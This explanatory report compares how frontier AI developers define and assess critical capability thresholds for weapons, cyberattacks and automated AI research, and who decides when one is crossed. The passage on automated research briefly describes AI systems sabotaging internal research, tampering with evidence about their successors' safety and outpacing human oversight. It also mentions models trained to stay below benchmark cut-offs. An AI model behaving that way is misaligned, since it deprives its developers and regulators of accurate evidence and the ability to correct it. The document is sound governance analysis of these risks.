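# Critical capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks: how they are defined and who checks whether they have been crossed

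## What is a critical capability threshold, and what follows when one is crossed?

A critical capability threshold is a level of some dangerous ability at which the developer of an AI model has promised to apply stronger safeguards or to halt. Helping an untrained person make a biological weapon is one such ability. Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangerous capabilities they test for and how they respond when they find them. The frameworks apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

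Companies use different terms for critical capability thresholds. Amazon calls them "Critical Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind calls them "Critical Capability Levels", and OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical. METR, a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The comparison lists twelve companies with frameworks, nine of which set capability thresholds.

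### From a harm to a safeguard

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The developer then describes how a model could lead to that harm (a "threat model") and identifies the ability this would depend on. The threshold is a description of that ability at a certain level. The developer tests each new model against this description and acts if the model has reached it.

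METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses biological weapons as an example. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build one today, so the scarcity of that expertise is a protection. A language model that could coach a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols would remove that protection. The developer of such a model would need to make sure that users, including its own staff, could not get this help. It would also need to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could bypass the restrictions. METR says the developer should not deploy the model, even internally, if it cannot prevent misuse. If it cannot prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with the ability until its security is good enough.

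Amazon tests in two rounds. It first runs a "maximal capability evaluation", which tries to find the most a model can do. If the result reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and runs a "safeguards evaluation" to find out whether they work. If they do not, Amazon promises not to release the model until it has better safeguards.

A developer can therefore still sell a model that has crossed a threshold. METR expected abilities that help with bioweapons to emerge alongside very beneficial ones, such as abilities that help with medical research, and thought a developer could continue if it could prevent both misuse and theft. OpenAI also holds that reducing risk does not generally mean reducing capability.

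### Why capability, and not computing power or risk

Regulators and researchers have proposed two other kinds of threshold. A training-compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer can estimate before training begins whether a model will cross the threshold, and there is little room for dispute.

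Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, warns that the EU threshold may soon fail to single out the most advanced models, because hundreds of models are estimated to exceed it within a few years. It suggests that the European Commission explore thresholds that account for capability. A computing threshold can also miss capable models. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning were producing new capabilities with less training than before, and a developer can add to a finished model's abilities with better tools and prompting.

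A risk threshold is a tolerated probability of harm. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's 2024 comparison of company policy with government guidance, discussed figures from 0.01% a year down to 0.00000001%. The figure applies to the risk a model would pose before any safeguards, so if a company chose 0.01% for one of its levels, any model with a higher unmitigated risk would belong in that level. IAPS judged that Anthropic's thresholds at the time were probably above 0.01% a year, meaning they allowed more risk than any figure in that range.

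Capability is easier to observe than probability of harm, though probability of harm is closer to what people care about. To estimate that probability, a developer would have to predict how many people will try to misuse a model, how often they will succeed and how often the safeguards will fail, for kinds of disaster that have never happened. METR's 2023 case for capability thresholds was also partly political. People who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry could both accept a rule that stops development if tests find a dangerous ability and otherwise lets it continue. METR acknowledged that this argument depends on accurate tests. The science was very new, and nobody could be sure of building tests that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

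Thresholds no longer always depend on capability alone. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define their tiers of risk by capability but lets them add estimates of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further. Its table of thresholds has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry depends partly on how heavily people rely on an AI system and how much access to sensitive assets they have given it. The same model could therefore be below that threshold in one company and above it in another. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which present its argument and evidence for how much risk its models pose overall.

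### The three usual domains

METR found that three threats appear most often in the frameworks. The first is help with weapons, usually labeled "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" (CBRN). Here developers mostly ask about uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with other available tools, such as an internet search. The second is cyberattacks, in which a model might find and exploit software flaws with little human effort. OpenAI worries that this automation would upset the current balance between attackers and defenders.

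Automated AI research, the third, means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, including building their own successors. The harm would be indirect. Amazon includes it because faster research could lead sooner to models with greater CBRN and cyber abilities. OpenAI includes it because capabilities might grow too fast for the company, in its oversight role, to find and manage the new risks, including loss of control of the AI system itself. Much of the danger would arise inside the company that built the model, whereas a weapons threshold concerns what a customer or a thief could do with one.

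Some companies add to this list or remove items from it. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and demoted nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research. A company that sets no threshold for a domain has made no promise about what it will do if its models become dangerous in that domain.

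### Where the frameworks came from

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* traces the idea to METR, then called ARC Evals. METR had been consulting with several parties about it when Anthropic published the first such company policy on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR published a page on what it thought a good policy should contain. A developer should state which observations would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it relies on, how it will catch early warnings, and whether it is prepared to pause. It should also give outsiders some way to verify that it is keeping its commitments. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and in October, after readers complained, it edited the page to say clearly that it did not regard them as a substitute for regulation.

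OpenAI published its first framework that December. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, also from 2023, described a practice of setting thresholds in advance, committing to specific measures at each, and being ready to pause if the measures were not in place.

The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government announced that each company would publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". In the most extreme circumstances, if safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that published frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more companies later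 signed the commitments, bringing the total to twenty, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

Anthropic, the first company to publish such a framework, originally promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. METR had foreseen this problem in 2023 and suggested an exception that would let a developer continue because of its rivals, provided it said openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear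 evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research institute, worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change makes the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. They still came to support it because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not honour. They also report a justification for the change that applies to every framework of this type. If crossing a threshold means very costly safeguards or a pause, the developer has a reason not to declare that its model has crossed it. More severe consequences strengthen that incentive, even though they make the threshold more protective on paper.

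### Before release, or during development

Frameworks also differ in when the promise takes effect. Amazon promises not to publicly release a model that has reached a threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place. It tests models during training but does not promise to stop training because of what it finds. This is narrower than the Seoul pledge, which also covered development. METR's comparison lists Amazon among the nine companies that state conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight that state conditions for halting development.

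OpenAI's policy has two capability tiers, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, whether or not it plans to release the model.

A framework that applies only at release would miss some risks, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. Thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and a model that automates AI research has its main effect inside the company.

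OpenAI applied the development trigger to its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It paused internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to the model's training and evaluation. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

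By then OpenAI was revising the framework itself, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In its later statements, OpenAI moves more of the checking to before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Anthropic's risk reports also cover some models that only its staff use, and must include any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

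### Who takes part in the decision

The developer's own staff run most of the tests, and its executives decide how to respond to the results. At Amazon, the testing team reports any result above a threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguard plan and decides whether to release the model.

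At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. Test scores alone do not determine the finding, because the group also considers how sound the tests were. It then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

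At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Both must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

Governments have mostly advised companies and tested models. At the Seoul summit, the companies agreed to take input on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. Twenty-seven nations also agreed there to work on their own shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, it said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

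External reviewers can examine whether the evidence supports a developer's verdict on a model, or whether the threshold is in the right place. METR gave Amazon feedback on its framework while Amazon was drafting it. OpenAI may bring in outside testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper study and suitable testers are available. Anthropic requires a full external review of a risk report when a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also call for a public or private review of all or part of a report. Reviewers may publish their disagreements in a public review, but none of the three companies gives an outside reviewer a veto.

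## What must a threshold specify to be testable?

A threshold is testable only if it is clear what would count as crossing it. For misuse, the threshold must specify six things: who is using the model, what they are trying to do, what they could have done without it, how much better they do with it, how reliably they succeed, and how much harm would follow. With all six, a tester can design a study and say in advance which result would mean the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer leaves one out, someone has to decide it later, often after the results are known.

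*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, reproduces an Anthropic threshold that came fairly close to being testable. The threshold was whether a model could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or deploying CBRN weapons. Anthropic would compare what these people could do with full access to the model and what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming that they had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. The wording specified the user, the task, the baseline and the time allowed, but gave no figure for how much assistance counted as significant.

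The Frontier Model Forum found the same gap in all its members' biological thresholds. Each describes the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so each company has to judge for itself how much uplift crosses the threshold. The brief suggested that the industry agree on what "significant" means. Nine months later, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) repeated the suggestion word for word.

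### Amazon's weapons and cyber thresholds

A model reaches Amazon's weapons threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction gives a "non-subject matter expert" enough "material uplift" to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. Uplift here means help beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide.

A "non-subject matter expert" could be someone who left school at sixteen or someone with a doctorate in a neighbouring field. The two would get very different results from the same model, so whoever recruits a study's participants strongly influences its outcome.

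Amazon explains in a footnote that controlled trials can measure uplift by comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not. It does not say how large the difference must be to count as "material uplift."

"Reliably" also has no success rate attached. Nine working weapons in ten attempts would surely qualify, but it is unclear whether five would. The Frontier Model Forum sees some value in words like this because they account for practical difficulty, since a model may explain a procedure well to someone who still cannot carry it out in a laboratory. But such words can also put a threshold above the point where the danger begins. A terrorist group needs to succeed only once, so a model that raised its chances from 1% to 10% would be very dangerous even though the group still could not succeed reliably.

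The task is also broad, because Amazon uses one sentence to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which differ enormously in how hard they are to make and how many people they kill. Amazon says its thresholds concern severe risks to public safety but does not set a minimum number of casualties.

Amazon's cyber threshold describes the user better, as a "moderately skilled actor", for example someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. The model must provide material uplift that would enable this person to discover "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and to automate their development and exploitation. Amazon does not explain what makes a vulnerability high-value. Read literally, the threshold also requires both discovery and automation, so a model that was excellent at finding flaws but left the user to write the attack code would stay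 below it.

A threshold defined for one type of user leaves out others. The Frontier Model Forum notes that cyber frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, such as state hacking groups, though these may be able to do the most harm. It also remains unclear how to count uplift that is small for each attacker but reaches a large number of them.

### The baseline

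Uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they could do without it. Amazon compares its models with whatever is publicly available. If that includes other companies' chatbots, every new release raises the baseline. Amazon's models could then become steadily better at biology without ever showing material uplift, because other companies' models had improved as well.

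The Frontier Model Forum calls a baseline that changes over time a "shifting goalpost" and says that fixing it to a particular year can prevent this. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for one of its biological thresholds. But the Forum thinks a fixed baseline may be too inflexible to last as the world changes. A developer that kept using one would eventually attribute to its new model help that anyone could get elsewhere. A fixed baseline is also hard to test against, because a control group cannot easily search the internet as it was in 2021.

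A fixed baseline shows how much AI has added to the danger, while a moving one shows how much this particular release adds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Google DeepMind's thresholds against a baseline without generative AI. The company considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This seems better because a rival's release can then change what Google does about a dangerous ability, but not whether Google acknowledges it.

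### The current wordings compared

The table gives shortened versions of six developers' weapons and cyber thresholds. Meta's entry comes from its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its 2025 framework. OpenAI's comes from its April 2025 framework, which it was revising in August 2026. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Baseline |
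|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | Material uplift that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Material uplift that enables a moderately skilled person to find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | Other public research and tools |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | **High:** meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment, makes a biological threat without human intervention | **High:** removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. **Critical:** finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Tools of 2021 for High weapons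 threshold; none stated for cyber |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | **Critical level:** uplift to people with low to medium resources, with additional expected harm at severe scale. **Tracked level:** uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Uplift with high-impact attacks, with additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | **Known weapons:** significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. **New weapons:** replaces scarce specialists for a well-resourced team | None in this policy | Best AI models of 2023 for new weapons; none stated for known ones |
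| Meta, version 2 | Substantial contribution to a threat scenario, such as low-skilled groups succeeding at complex chemical or biological work | Substantial contribution to a threat scenario, such as a major breach of a typically defended organisation | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
| xAI, as METR described it in December 2025 | Quantitative thresholds for malicious use, including CBRN weapons | Quantitative thresholds for malicious use, including cyber weapons | Benchmark scores |

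Anthropic's cyber entry is empty because its 2025 policy named cyber operations as a concern but said the exact threshold was not yet clear, and the 2026 rewrite dropped the category. The company still assesses cyber offence under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California law. That framework sorts model capabilities into tiers.

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most closely specified of those in the table. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the team as one with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model must do work that would otherwise require one of a small number ("e.g., hundreds") of world-leading specialists, and the weapon must be capable of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) says in its change log it revised this threshold in May "to better track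 the threat model of concern". Even so, nobody can test it directly, because a tester cannot ask a team to build and release a pandemic agent. Testers have to rely on proxy tests, measurable tasks that stand in for the real one.

Meta's thresholds have become easier to reach in one respect. In 2025, they depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model now reaches the High tier if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to one, which is possible even when other tools would also have worked. One of Meta's cyber scenarios includes a measurable criterion, that the model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, at significantly less cost or time. However, Meta withholds the full list of steps and abilities in each scenario for security reasons, so an outsider cannot reproduce the whole assessment. The Critical tier also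 depends partly on whether Meta can mitigate the risk, so two equally capable models could end up in different tiers, even though Meta describes its tiers as measures of risk before mitigation.

Cyber thresholds also depend on how well the target is defended. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical threshold to "hardened" ones. The Frontier Model Forum found limited consensus on best practice in security, so testers may disagree about whether a simulated network is hardened enough.

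*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, calls the High cyber threshold vague and objects to the word "automating", since AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. The word "including" in the threshold may allow for that case, but an evaluator would have to argue that it does. The critique also describes the Critical threshold as "extremely high". Less than a year and a half after publishing that threshold, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached it.

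### Benchmark scores or descriptions

Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine had capability thresholds: those of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had none. This count indicates little about how testable the thresholds are. It includes Microsoft, which deliberately uses qualitative thresholds because it wants flexibility while the science is young, as well as xAI and the coding company Magic, which METR singles out for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Magic also describes dangerous abilities in words, but calls these descriptions "illustrative".

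A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If a developer promises to act when a model scores above a stated figure, anyone with access to the model and the benchmark can check the score. The developer also cannot reinterpret the threshold after seeing the result. According to METR, the EU's code of practice also asks for measurable tiers.

A score can stop indicating the level of ability it did when the developer chose it as a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways this happens. In contamination, a model's training data includes material from the benchmark, which inflates its score. In saturation, models score so highly that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. A developer could also train a model to stay below a cut-off, or train it on similar tasks so that its score rises faster than its ability. And a benchmark may have measured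 something slightly different from the danger from the start, as with cyber tests, whose simulated networks often have no defenders.

Anthropic found specific commitments awkward in the first year of its policy. The policy specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, and the company replaced them with tests it considered stronger. On one reading, it should have amended the policy first. The policy also mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin to cover growth in a model's scale between tests, which the evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish. Anthropic reported both as shortfalls and concluded that it needed more flexibility. Its changes may well have been sensible, but outsiders could not have seen that it had departed from its policy if the policy had been less specific.

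A threshold that describes a harm stays useful for longer than one based on a benchmark score. "Enables novices to create known biological threats" will mean much the same in five years, but people can disagree about whether a model meets that description. Google says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The people making these judgements usually work for the company that would have to pay for the safeguards.

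Google defines its critical levels with descriptions, but it also sets "alert thresholds", which can draw on test results and expert opinion. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates how close the model is to the critical level. It can then move the alert threshold if it finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable. An imperfect benchmark is good enough for deciding when to investigate, and Google uses the description to judge whether the model has reached the critical level. To rely on this process, outsiders would need to know when and why Google moves an alert threshold.

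### Expected harm as a common unit

Differences in wording also make it hard to tell whether two companies would treat the same model alike. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it, though companies could still adopt stricter thresholds. They fear that without a common minimum, a company with strict thresholds will come under pressure to match laxer competitors.

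For weapons and cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues would translate each threshold into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm of a success. They calculate this with and without AI, subtract, and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. They then adjust for how the company releases the model. A model that the public can use through the company's own servers has a factor of 1. Restricted access has a lower factor, and publishing the weights can have a higher one, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

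Many attacks have several stages, all of which must succeed. P is then the chance of passing the first stage, multiplied by the chance of passing the second given success at the first, and so on. Sometimes an attacker has alternatives, such as entering a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw. If each has a 30% chance of working and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%.

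Anterola and colleagues compare how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI word their cyber thresholds. They conclude that OpenAI's High threshold and Google's describe roughly the same harm, which makes a common minimum feasible for cyber thresholds. Neither of the other two companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold. They also point out that OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, whereas Google defines its own by the harm that would result. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google's.

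The numbers are much less settled than the method. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. Their evidence of what models can do comes from tests on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. But they chose the success rates, attack volumes and release factors themselves, as illustrations. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure, and for automated AI research they propose measuring the pace of AI progress instead.

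Their approach would turn an argument about the word "material" into one about N, P and h, which evidence can at least inform. It would also bring back the main weakness of risk thresholds, since someone has to estimate how many people will attempt an attack. Anterola and colleagues want the calculation to inform where companies set their capability thresholds, not to decide whether a company releases a model.

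### A 30% success rate against 20%

Suppose a developer gives novices a laboratory task that someone making a known biological weapon would have to master. The success rate is 30% among novices with the model and 20% among those with only ordinary tools. The model has raised the success rate by ten percentage points, a relative increase of 50%.

Amazon's threshold is probably not crossed, because people who fail seven times in ten do not succeed "reliably". Without that word, the answer would depend on whether ten points of uplift is "material". OpenAI's High threshold has no reliability requirement, so the model crosses it if the help is "meaningful" and the control group had the tools of 2021. If the control group had today's tools, the study may have understated the model's uplift over OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

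Under Anthropic's framework, the model might cross the threshold for known weapons, depending on what "significantly help" means and how destructive the weapon is. The study could not show that the model crosses the threshold for new weapons, because a novice's success at a known task is not evidence that the model can replace a world-leading specialist. Under Meta's 2025 wording, the model did not "uniquely enable" success, because one novice in five succeeded without it. Under Meta's current wording, it may still "substantially contribute".

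Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" can be read in two ways. If the extra harm only has to come from severe attacks, a higher success rate is enough to cross the threshold. If the extra harm must be severe in total, whether the threshold is crossed depends on how many people would try, which the study did not measure. With 100 attempts a year, the model would raise the number of successes from 20 to 30. If it also encouraged another 50 people to try, there would be 45.

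A numerical rule would give a clear answer, but the answer would depend on the number chosen. The same results cross a threshold of 25% success with the model but fall short of a threshold of double the control group's rate.

The study also tested only one task, while the thresholds concern building a whole weapon. If building the weapon takes five such tasks in a row, and the model raises the chance of passing each from 20% to 30%, the chance of completing all five rises from 0.03% to 0.24%, more than sevenfold. But if the weapon also requires a step that a novice cannot complete even with the model's help, such as obtaining a controlled material, the model makes no difference to the outcome.

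Finally, the difference might be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points. Whether that counts as crossing a threshold depends on whether the developer must show that the model has reached it or that it hasn't. Amazon promises to withhold a model that lacks safeguards if its evaluations "demonstrate" that the model has reached a threshold, and an interval that includes zero is weak evidence of that. OpenAI took precautions with Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. By that standard, a possible uplift of 22 points would be a reason to take precautions.

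## Where do developers draw the line for automated AI research?

Thresholds for automated AI research concern a developer's ordinary use of its own models, whereas the weapons and cyber thresholds all describe a person who does harm with a model's help. The harm from automated research comes from what the developer's later models can do and how soon they arrive. Developers disagree widely about when this becomes dangerous. Amazon sets its threshold at the point where AI could replace human researchers entirely, while a company can reach Anthropic's with all its researchers still working.

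### A danger without an attacker

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI research for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes two dangers that came out of the workshop. The first is that people could lose oversight of the research. Researchers already struggle to understand everything today's systems produce. If AI did more of the work, less of it would be in a form people could follow, and they would have less time to read it. The second danger is that if capabilities improve faster, researchers, executives and governments will have less time to notice a new ability and respond to it.

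Either danger can arise without the other. A laboratory could hand most of its research to AI without going any faster, or go much faster while its staff still understood the work. Most of the thresholds below detect one danger better than the other.

In the most troubling scenarios, each model speeds up work on the next. The computer scientist I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1964. Workshop participants disagreed sharply about how likely it is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now.

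Much of this could happen before anyone outside the company has seen the model. Toner and colleagues found that frontier developers already use their best models, often before releasing them, to build better ones. One employee at the workshop was using internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. If research speeds up, the gap between public and internal models may widen. Outsiders might then see few effects until the resulting systems left the company and suddenly had a very large impact.

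Automated AI research can be dangerous even if nobody steals the model's weights, though theft would increase the danger. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded some kinds of insider from the attackers covered by one of its security standards. It explained that the threat at its lower AI research level generally came from AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage", not from stolen weights. A model that helps train its successors could influence them and tamper with the evidence about whether they are safe.

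The developer also has better evidence about automated AI research than about weapons. Google has to assume that outsiders may try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's ability to help with an attack. But it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google does to speed up AI research, so alongside its tests it may use records of its own progress, which outsiders cannot collect.

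### Amazon's threshold, clause by clause

Amazon sets its threshold at AI that is "capable of replacing human researchers". The AI must also be capable of "fully automating" the work of researching and developing frontier models and that of their deployment, and Amazon adds that these are models "that will pose severe risk". Its examples of severe risk are faster development of enhanced CBRN weapons and of offensive cyber methods. This wording dates from February 2025. Amazon said it would revisit the framework at least once a year, but it appears not to have published a newer version, and outside reviewers have examined its Nova models against this one.

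The words "capable of" mean that this threshold depends on a model's abilities, so a model could reach it even if Amazon replaced none of its researchers. The threshold also has no cost limit. Read literally, it covers a system that could do the researchers' jobs, even if it cost a hundred times their salaries.

The phrase "replacing human researchers" does not specify which researchers or how many. The words that follow show that it means all of them, not just a few junior staff, because a model has not fully automated research if a person must still do part of it.

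"Fully automating" covers three activities. In Toner and colleagues' description of the first two, research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide how to divide up the computing power, while research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and fix what breaks. A model would not meet the threshold if it did all the engineering but needed people to choose the experiments, or if it did both jobs but could not put the finished product into service. It is unclear how far "deployment" extends. At Amazon, senior leaders decide whether to release a model, and the company might want people to make that decision however good its models became. The threshold presumably depends on whether AI could make that decision competently, which would be hard to test.

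The last clause describes the models that the AI would build. "That will pose severe risk" could be a further condition for reaching the threshold. If so, a system that could build excellent successors with no dangerous abilities would stay below it, and testers would have to judge the dangers of models that did not yet exist. Amazon could instead be describing what full automation would lead to, in which case the clause adds nothing to the test. The grammar favours the first reading, but the second makes the threshold more workable.

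On the stricter reading, a model reaches the threshold only if all of these are true:

- it can replace the human researchers
- it can fully automate research, development and deployment
- the frontier models it would build will pose severe risk.

One failure is enough to keep a model below Amazon's threshold. Suppose AI does nine tenths of a laboratory's work almost instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their usual speed. If labour were the only constraint, research would go ten times as fast, and five years of progress would take six months. In practice, limited computing power and the time experiments take would slow it down. But even at the full tenfold speed, the model would be below the threshold if it still needed people for the last tenth.

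The consequences of crossing a threshold are limited too, because Amazon ties its promise to public deployment. It introduces its thresholds as capabilities that could do significant harm "if misused", and designs its safeguards to prevent misuse. Its safety measures stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability after release, and its security measures stop people from stealing the weights or removing the guardrails. Together these could prevent a customer from using the model to build dangerous successors, but would not prevent Amazon from doing so internally.

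### Replacing a worker, replacing the process, or speeding up the field

The other developers define the threshold by comparing the AI with a worker, judging whether it could take over the whole research process, or measuring how fast AI is improving. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each used more than one of these approaches.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Anthropic used a similar comparison in 2025, with an entry-level researcher. Comparing a model with a worker is useful because a company knows what such a person does and can set the model the same tasks. But the job changes as AI takes over parts of it. A junior researcher who no longer writes code will spend the time on something else, and a model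 that could have done the old job may be unable to do the new one. The comparison can also understate the effect, because a company that can replace one engineer with a model can run many copies of it.

Amazon's threshold covers the whole process. So does Google's "automation level", which a model reaches if it could do everything done by "any team of researchers at Google" that works on making AI more capable, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's threshold is reached if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Neither company requires the AI to handle deployment or requires proof that its successors would be dangerous. Both thresholds are therefore easier to reach than Amazon's, although their cost limits would exclude some very expensive systems that Amazon's wording includes.

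The third design measures the pace of progress. Google's "acceleration level" applies to a model that has already been used to speed up AI development, so that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI's Critical level is fully automated AI research, and the company accepts either of two signs of it: an AI research scientist of superhuman ability, or an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months. OpenAI wrote these definitions in April 2025 and was still applying the framework in August 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, either observed or expected.

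A threshold based on the pace of AI progress can detect danger however a laboratory divides the work between people and machines. Google expects acceleration to come from several models built into its workflows, so a test of any one model could miss it. But pace is a poor measure of oversight, and the cause of faster progress is hard to identify. The pace might double because the company bought more chips, so Anthropic also requires that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

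Google's wording requires that a model has "been used" to accelerate research, so nobody could find that a new model was above this level before it was used for research. Yet Google promises to review the remaining risk before it uses such a model internally for high-risk purposes, which include automating AI research. Its alert thresholds may give earlier notice.

### Comparing a doubling with a fivefold speed-up

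Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's fivefold pace and Anthropic's doubling can produce the same amount of extra progress. A year at double speed produces two years of progress, which is twelve months more than usual. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, as they assume, five times the usual speed produces fifteen months of progress, also twelve more than usual. They think it takes more advanced capabilities to trigger OpenAI's version, so they treat it as the least that all three companies have accepted. Their proposed common minimum is therefore a model that causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

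To measure this, they use an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The rate of progress is

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

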